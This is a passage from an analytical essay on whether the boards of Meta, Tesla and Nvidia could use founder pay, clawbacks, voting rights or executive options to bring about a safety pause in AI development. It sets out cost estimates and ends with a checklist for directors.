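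Six days later the board unanimously reinstated him. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reported that a petition for his return had gathered nearly 200,000 signatures, not all of them genuine, and that President Trump had called for his return the day before. NVIDIA said that meetings with Huang had satisfied the directors about his candour and that input from senior officials had reassured them about national security. A governance expert quoted in CBS News' *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said* instead saw a "lack of courage".

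If the expert is right, the directors can act against the share price but can't keep doing so for two weeks. A safety halt would bring the same pressure from investors and customers, and probably from a president who has called fear of AI a hoax. The episode did leave the board with a separate chair and a new committee of independent directors for national security and export control. That committee could recommend refusing a sale, but its job is to make sure Nvidia obeys the trade rules, which doesn't cover the danger of the models that customers train.

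### Sorting the halts by cause

The table groups 14 of these halts by their main cause.

| Main cause | Halts | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator or government | Meta's AI training in Europe and its AI tools in Brazil (2024); Tesla's driving software for new users (2023); Nvidia's best chips for China (2022) and the H20 (2025) | Meta and Tesla resumed within a year; Nvidia designed weaker chips, and later won permission to sell the H20 |
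| Lawsuit | Facebook's face recognition (2021); Meta's AI characters for teenagers (2026) | Facebook deleted the data; Meta began work on a version with parental controls |
| Product failure | Galactica (2022); Llama 4 Behemoth (2025); a version of Tesla's driving software (2021); Optimus production (2025) | Meta moved on to other models; Tesla fixed the software and redesigned the robot |
| Cost | Dojo (2025) | Musk announced a restart after five months |
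| Safety judgement | Voicebox (2023); the Muse agent (2026) | Meta kept Voicebox private and released Muse after several months |
| Pay | None | |

Some cases could go in another row. Tesla withdrew its software in 2021 because of a dangerous fault, so this was partly a safety judgement. Meta's lawyers and its safety staff may both have wanted to keep teenagers away from the AI characters.

The table probably undercounts safety judgements. The public learns about a halt when a regulator orders it or when a company has already announced the product, but a lab can cancel a training run without telling anyone. The count is also biased upward, because a company that is late would rather say it was being careful than admit that its product didn't work.

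No board has offered any of these founders money to halt AI work, so the empty row for pay doesn't show that such an offer would fail. It does show that halts happen without one. There is also no clear case of an existing pay award preventing a halt, though a founder would be unlikely to disclose that.

Regulators caused more of these halts than anyone else, but they acted over privacy, road safety and military competition with China, not because a model was becoming too capable. The companies usually found a way to continue. The founders also had little to lose in most cases, and even the H20 halt affected only one chip in one country. A safety pause might stop all of Meta's frontier training or most of Nvidia's sales, and none of the three founders has yet faced a decision of that size.

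Meta's conduct in 2022 is the closest thing to a precedent, because the sums were large and the project mattered to the founder. Zuckerberg accepted heavy cuts to everything around the metaverse but kept the metaverse itself. If a board offered him money to slow AI without specifying what to stop, he would probably do something similar, pausing the products he cares about least and continuing the training runs.

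## Designing pay that could change a pause decision

A board that wants to pay a founder to pause first has to estimate what the pause would cost them. Nobody knows how far the shares would fall, so the calculations below assume a 10% drop at each company for illustration. A 20% drop would double the losses on the founders' shares.

### What a board would have to pay

Zuckerberg owns about 342 million Meta shares, or 13.5% of the company. They were worth $226 billion at the end of 2025, so a 10% fall would have cost him about $23 billion. By early November 2026 the price was about $610, according to Phillips (2026), in *A Retiree Who Bought 1,000 Meta Shares at $38 Just Watched Zuckerberg*. At that price his shares were worth $209 billion, and a 10% fall would cost him $21 billion.

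Making up for that would take more than $21 billion, because Zuckerberg owns part of the company that pays him. If Meta gives him $100, in cash or new shares, his existing stake bears $13.50 of the cost. The same is true of any founder:

> Payment needed = (loss on the existing stake + expected pay lost) ÷ (1 − founder's share of the company)

For Zuckerberg, that comes to about $24 billion.

Musk has more to lose. If Tesla is worth $1.4 trillion, his one-fifth stake is worth $280 billion, and a 10% fall would cost him $28 billion. A pause could also keep him from earning tranches of his award. If he thinks he has a 20% chance of taking Tesla to $5 trillion, which would earn him seven tranches worth $267 billion, and that a pause would halve that chance, his expected pay would drop by about $27 billion. Tesla would therefore have to pay him $68 billion in total.

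Huang's shares, excluding those in his foundation, were worth about $152 billion at January's price. If the price fell 10%, he would lose about $15 billion, more than 400 times his pay for fiscal 2026.

| | Zuckerberg at Meta | Musk at Tesla | Huang at Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing stake | $209 billion | $280 billion | $152 billion |
| Loss if the shares fall 10% | $21 billion | $28 billion | $15 billion |
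| Expected pay lost | none | $27 billion | negligible |
| Payment needed | $24 billion | $68 billion | $16 billion |

The 10% assumption is probably too low for Nvidia. If a halt to most of its chip sales halved the company's value, Huang would lose $76 billion.

The payments in the table cover only financial losses. Zuckerberg's would triple if he also wanted 20% of his fortune for giving up the work. Tax would raise the payments further, because a Californian would lose about half of such an award to income tax, and a fall in the price of shares he never meant to sell would not reduce his tax.

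Still, the $24 billion payment is small next to what the pause would cost. If Meta's value fell 10%, its other shareholders would lose about $134 billion, and paying Zuckerberg would add about a sixth to that. Shareholders who could accept the pause could probably accept the payment too.

The fall might also be smaller than 10%, because a pause saves money. Meta expects to spend $135 billion to $140 billion on capital projects in 2026. *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026) reports that its free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell to minus $2.1 billion in the third quarter. If a pause halved capital spending for a year, Meta would save about $68 billion, or more than 4% of its value. Investors who think Meta is overspending on AI might welcome that. Zuckerberg's shares would then give him no reason to avoid a pause, and a payment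 would only have to make up for his attachment to the work.

### Who would have to agree

Zuckerberg can block any pay plan at Meta, because the directors who would draw it up depend on his votes.

Even so, the directors recently got Zuckerberg to sign a contract that limits what he does. On 3 August, during the dispute over California's billionaire tax, his lawyers asked for a pay package like those other founders had recently received, according to *Zuckerberg would be ‘paying to serve’ under wealth tax, Meta says* (Dina, 2026). He did not get one. Three directors negotiated with him for months, and Gerut reports that they talked about resigning at one point. Meta agreed to give every shareholder one new non-voting share for each share they own. Zuckerberg can sell a fifth of his new shares at once. Meta will release the rest over eight years while he runs the company, at 2.5% of his new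 shares a quarter. In return, he promised to live in California, or wherever Meta is based, for those eight years.

This is the closest any of the three companies has come to a pause contract. Zuckerberg had a reason to bargain, since courts closely review a deal that benefits a controlling shareholder unless independent directors approve it. But he gave up little by making the promise, because he had already lived in California for two decades and can leave if "material unforeseen circumstances" arise. Other shareholders had no say. Meta's *Information Statement* (2026) explains that his holding companies, with 56.1% of the votes, approved the new shares in writing on 20 October, without a meeting.

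To add a safety clause to Musk's pay, Tesla would need the agreement of its directors, its shareholders and Musk, because a board can't remove terms he values from an award it has already granted. Two directors, Denholm and Kathleen Wilson-Thompson, handled his pay in 2025, while Musk and his brother Kimbal stayed out of the discussions, according to Boardroom Alpha's *Elon Musk Gets $24 Billion Stock Award from Tesla Board*. Shareholders then approved the larger award even though ISS and Glass Lewis had recommended voting against it, according to Meridian Compensation Partners. If Musk opposed a safety clause, they would probably side with him.

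Nvidia's pay committee can rewrite Huang's bonus goals every year without asking him or the shareholders. Of the three boards, Nvidia's has the most freedom to act but the least existing pay to adjust. It could in principle grant an award of $16 billion, but the directors would surely want a shareholder vote first.

Any of these boards would also need a reason that a court would accept. Directors have to act in the company's interest, and paying a founder to shrink the business looks like a gift unless the pause protects shareholders from something, such as lawsuits or a government ban. That is easier to argue about a robot that injures customers than about a danger spread across the whole world.

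### Dropping the growth targets

The cheapest change is to stop penalizing founders for a pause, which costs nothing until a founder pauses. Tesla and Nvidia already relax some of their founders' targets when a government orders a pause. Tesla could extend its clause to a pause Musk chooses himself, if independent directors certify it. Nvidia's committee could do the same for a pause the company chooses.

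But the founder would still lose money on his own shares. Musk would lose $28 billion on his stake and would still need to reach each market value target to earn a tranche. At Nvidia, the change would protect a bonus that Huang would hardly notice losing.

Zuckerberg has no pay targets to drop, but his October agreement contains something similar. Dina reports that shareholders will receive more non-voting shares each time Meta's price doubles from $580.60, as long as returns average at least 10% a year. At that rate, the price doubles in a little over seven years, so a slower doubling would count only if dividends made up the difference. A pause that held the price down would delay the next batch of shares that Zuckerberg could sell without losing votes. The committee could ask to exclude the pause from the period used to calculate average returns, which would remove this penalty at almost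 no cost.

If a pay award excuses voluntary pauses, a founder could use the exemption to cover ordinary delays. Tesla missed its 2025 goal for Optimus robots because they were hard to build. Had Musk's award excused voluntary pauses, he would have had a reason to call that delay a safety measure. Directors should be suspicious if a founder asks for the exemption when a product is already behind schedule, or resumes work as soon as he has secured a tranche of the award.

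### Paying for a verified pause

A board could instead pay the founder for each month that specified work stays stopped. The contract would have to define the work in units an outsider can count. At Meta, these could be training runs above a set amount of computing, which an auditor would check against data centre records. At Tesla, they could be robot deliveries. Nvidia would find this easiest, because export rules already define advanced chips by their performance and the company tracks who buys them. Meta could hold the payment in a separate account and release it only after the pause ended, so a founder who resumed early would get nothing.

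This is the only design that deals directly with the loss on the founder's shares. Its main weakness is that people paid to stop one thing often do more of something similar. Since the 1980s, the American government has paid farmers to take land out of production. The economist JunJie Wu estimated in 2000 that farmers in the central United States brought about 20 other acres into cultivation for every 100 they retired under the scheme.

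Zuckerberg could rent computing from another company or split one large training run into several that each fall below the limit. Musk could avoid the limit much more simply by moving the work to SpaceX, which a contract with Tesla would not cover.

Payment could also encourage the behaviour it is supposed to stop. If a founder can collect $24 billion for halting an alarming project, he has a reason to start one, and the price of a pause rises as the project becomes more valuable. A board could limit this by fixing the formula in advance and offering the payment only once. But a single offer might expire before the danger was clear enough for anyone to want a pause.

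Spending is a good early test of whether a pause is real. If Meta kept buying as many AI chips as before and moved its researchers to a project with a new name, it would probably be paying for delayed announcements.

### Making a disaster cost the founder

Some companies can take back pay after things go wrong. Since 2015, British regulators have required banks to be able to reclaim bonuses for at least seven years, because bankers had collected large sums for deals that later failed. Meta also has a repayment policy, but it applies only when the company has to correct its accounts, and it could not affect Zuckerberg, who has no bonus to repay.

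A repayment clause would matter only if it covered Zuckerberg's shares. Those shares would already lose value after a disaster, so the clause would add the most incentive where the harm to outsiders was much greater than the harm to Meta. It can't add enough in the worst cases, because Zuckerberg can't lose more than everything he has. Suppose a Meta model caused $5 trillion of damage. Meta is worth about $1.5 trillion, and a founder who cared only about money would ignore any damage beyond what he could lose.

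It makes more sense to penalise carelessness before any disaster happens. Zuckerberg could agree to forfeit 1% of his shares if an outside panel found that Meta had broken its own published safety framework. That would cost him about $2.1 billion, some 2,000 times the maximum fine for one violation under California's SB 53. Meta would have shares to take, because the October agreement has already locked up most of his new non-voting shares, which are worth about $83 billion at November's price. But the clause would need his agreement, which he has not given.

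A founder could weaken the threat by selling shares or by hedging, which means making investments that pay out if the share price falls. Meta already bans its executives from hedging and limits the loans Zuckerberg can take against his shares to 5% of their value, or about $10 billion. Tesla restricts Musk's award more tightly, because he must wait years before selling the shares he earns.

Large penalties also give people a reason to hide mistakes. If staff stopped reporting safety incidents while outside researchers kept finding them, directors should assume that staff were hiding bad news because of the clause. The panel would also need to be independent of Zuckerberg, which Meta's own directors can't be while he elects them.

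### Granting votes in return for safety terms

Tesla can offer Musk more voting power, which he has shown he wants. It has already issued all 423.7 million shares in his 2025 award, but he does not yet control their votes, according to Stocktwits. The board could let him vote some of them early if he gave an independent committee the power to hold back driving software or robots. He would lose the extra votes if he overruled the committee. This would cost other shareholders no money, and Musk has already accepted a similar deal at SpaceX.

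It would reduce their power, though, because Musk could use the extra votes to help elect directors who would drop the safety terms. The contract would therefore have to let only a majority of the other shareholders change those terms. SpaceX shows how such a bargain can go wrong, since Musk got the votes immediately and the conditions apply only to selling the shares. If a contract gives a founder votes when he signs and leaves the safety terms for later, he has no reason to finish negotiating them.

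Zuckerberg already has a majority of Meta's votes, so the company can only offer to protect that majority. It had an opportunity to do so in the October negotiations. Gerut explains that Meta had stopped buying back shares and wanted to raise money from investors, and that issuing ordinary shares would have diluted his votes. The non-voting shares prevented that dilution.

The directors' bargaining position was not very strong, because Meta could have issued about $700 billion of ordinary shares before Zuckerberg lost his voting majority. The tax was not a serious threat to his control either. Meta warned that paying it could cut his votes to about 53%, but he would have had to sell roughly $50 billion of stock at November's price for that to happen, and the bill could be $12 billion (Gioino, 2026, *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes*). The directors used much of whatever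 leverage they had to keep him in California.

Huang has never asked for extra votes, so this design has little to offer Nvidia.

### Offering recognition or money for a mission

If a founder wants pay partly as fair acknowledgement of success, a small award might have some of the effect of a large one. Nvidia's shareholders could vote to thank Huang for refusing a dangerous sale and award him a few million dollars. The company could take the award back if he resumed such sales early, as Germany can with its medals. The thanks would mean less at Meta, where Zuckerberg picks the directors who would be thanking him. He might care more about praise from scientists or a government.

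A company could also pay for something else the founder cares about. If Meta funded medical research in place of the gifts Zuckerberg could no longer make, he would pay no income tax on the money. But his philanthropy isn't short of funds, and if its spending did not rise after Meta's gift, Meta would have wasted its money.

Funding a Mars settlement in return for Musk slowing Tesla's AI could make things worse by helping to finance xAI's. The money would naturally go to SpaceX, which now also trains Grok. Even an independent Mars fund would have to buy most of its launches from SpaceX.

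Huang might prefer a guarantee for Nvidia to any payment for himself. A pay committee couldn't offer one, but a government could promise to buy a fixed quantity of chips once a halt ended. At Nvidia's 2026 rate of sales, covering six months could cost more than $160 billion.

### The executives below the founder

In March 2026, Meta gave its senior executives, but not Zuckerberg, the company's first stock options for top executives since it went public in 2012 (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Meta Offers Top Execs Stock Options for First Time Since IPO*). Each of these executives can buy 653,865 shares at prices from $1,116.08 to $3,727.12 (Chen, 2026, *Meta’s New Executive Pay Plan Ties Nearly $1 Billion to Stock Performance*). Meta would have to be worth about $9.46 trillion for its shares to reach the highest of these prices (Gerut, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI ambitions back in the spotlight*).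 One executive's options would then be worth about $626 million.

A gain of $626 million would equal 0.3% of Zuckerberg's fortune, but it could be most of what Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, ever earns. In April 2026 she owned about 13,000 Meta shares outright, worth $8 million at November's price, and at the end of 2025 Meta had promised her another $84 million in unvested shares. The options could pay her nearly seven times as much as those shares combined. She probably has other savings, since shares worth $54 million vested for her in 2025 alone, but the options could still increase her wealth several times over.

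They also give her and her colleagues a reason to oppose a pause. Even the options with the lowest exercise price will pay nothing unless Meta's share price rises 83% from its November level, and all of them expire in March 2031, according to Domain-b's *Meta boosts executive pay with stock options as AI talent race intensifies*. A one-year pause would use up about a fifth of their five-year life. Holders also have little to lose if a risky project pushes the price down, because options that are far from paying out are already worth little. Ferracone told Zillman that awards of this kind "create undue risk-taking", although she liked that Meta had spread them across a team.

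These executives would have to make a pause work. The chief technology officer would help stop the training runs, the chief legal officer would advise on whether Meta had broken the law, and Li would tell investors what the pause cost. All of them hold the options. Zuckerberg also recommends their pay to the committee, which gives them a further reason not to contradict him.

Employees who stand to lose money can force a board to reverse a decision. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. Many of them had been expecting to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. The directors reinstated him within five days. Loyalty to Altman also mattered, and the directors had not ordered a pause.

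Meta could remove this obstacle cheaply. Its four highest-paid executives after Zuckerberg held a total of about $273 million in unvested shares at the end of 2025. If a pause cut the share price by 10%, they would lose about $27 million. Meta would have to pay Zuckerberg nearly 900 times as much. The board could make up the executives' loss and extend the life of the options by the length of the pause.

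The committee could also reward a well-run pause through the annual bonus without rewriting the plan, because Meta sets no fixed performance targets for the bonus. For 2025, the committee used its own judgement to pay 115% of the target amount, after considering four priorities that included business results and "progress on societal issues". It gave credit for rebuilding Meta's AI programme, and could use the same discretion to reward stopping part of that programme.

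There is some evidence from banks that the pay of people below the chief executive affects risk. In a 2013 study of large American bank holding companies, Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored each bank on the strength of its risk management, partly by comparing the chief risk officer's pay with the chief executive's. Banks with high scores before the 2008 financial crisis took less extreme risk and performed better during it. Banks that were already cautious may have hired powerful risk officers, but the result is consistent with the idea that people who can refuse risky decisions need standing and pay of their own. Meta could give its most senior safety staff a good salary that does not depend on the share price.

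Investors have shown little support for linking pay to safety. In 2026 Proxy Impact, a shareholder advocacy group, asked Meta to study whether it could tie executives' pay to child safety. Its *Report on the Feasibility of Linking Child Safety Improvements to Executive Compensation* (2026) warned that lawsuits and new rules could force Meta to redesign its apps, which could reduce the advertising that brings in about 98% of its revenue. The proposal won 3.4% of the votes. Excluding Zuckerberg's shares, support was 11.1%, according to corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*. By the same calculation, 85% of the outside votes supported equal voting rights and 87% supported an annual vote on executive pay. Most outside shareholders were therefore willing to oppose Zuckerberg on governance but not on linking pay to child safety. Some may have accepted the board's answer that the bonus plan already rewarded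 progress on such issues.

Neutral executives could not make Zuckerberg pause, and he could replace anyone who tried. But the change could lower what people stand to lose by giving honest advice, and reduce resistance if he or a regulator decided to stop.

### A checklist and three verdicts

A director or investor who receives a proposal for pause pay can test it with these questions:

1. Does the offer exceed what the founder would lose on his own shares? If it doesn't, what else does it give him that he wants?
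2. Does the contract name the work that must stop, and can an outsider measure it?
3. Can the founder move the work to another company he controls?
4. Who decides whether he has kept the terms, and can he remove them?
5. Would he collect the money for a delay that was going to happen anyway?
6. Would the executives who advise him lose money by recommending a pause?

New pay for Zuckerberg is unlikely to cause a pause at Meta. It would cost at least $24 billion, he would have to agree to it, and he has shown more interest in keeping his votes than in being paid. The directors would do better to change the executives' options and bonuses, and to ask for safety terms the next time he needs their approval.

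Tesla should extend its exemption for government restrictions to voluntary pauses, and independent directors should decide which pauses qualify. That would remove a penalty for pausing, but it would not make up for the loss on Musk's shares or affect Grok.

Nvidia's committee can make the same change on its own authority and has little reason not to. But the change would barely affect Huang's finances, so the directors would influence a pause more by refusing particular sales themselves than by paying him to refuse them.
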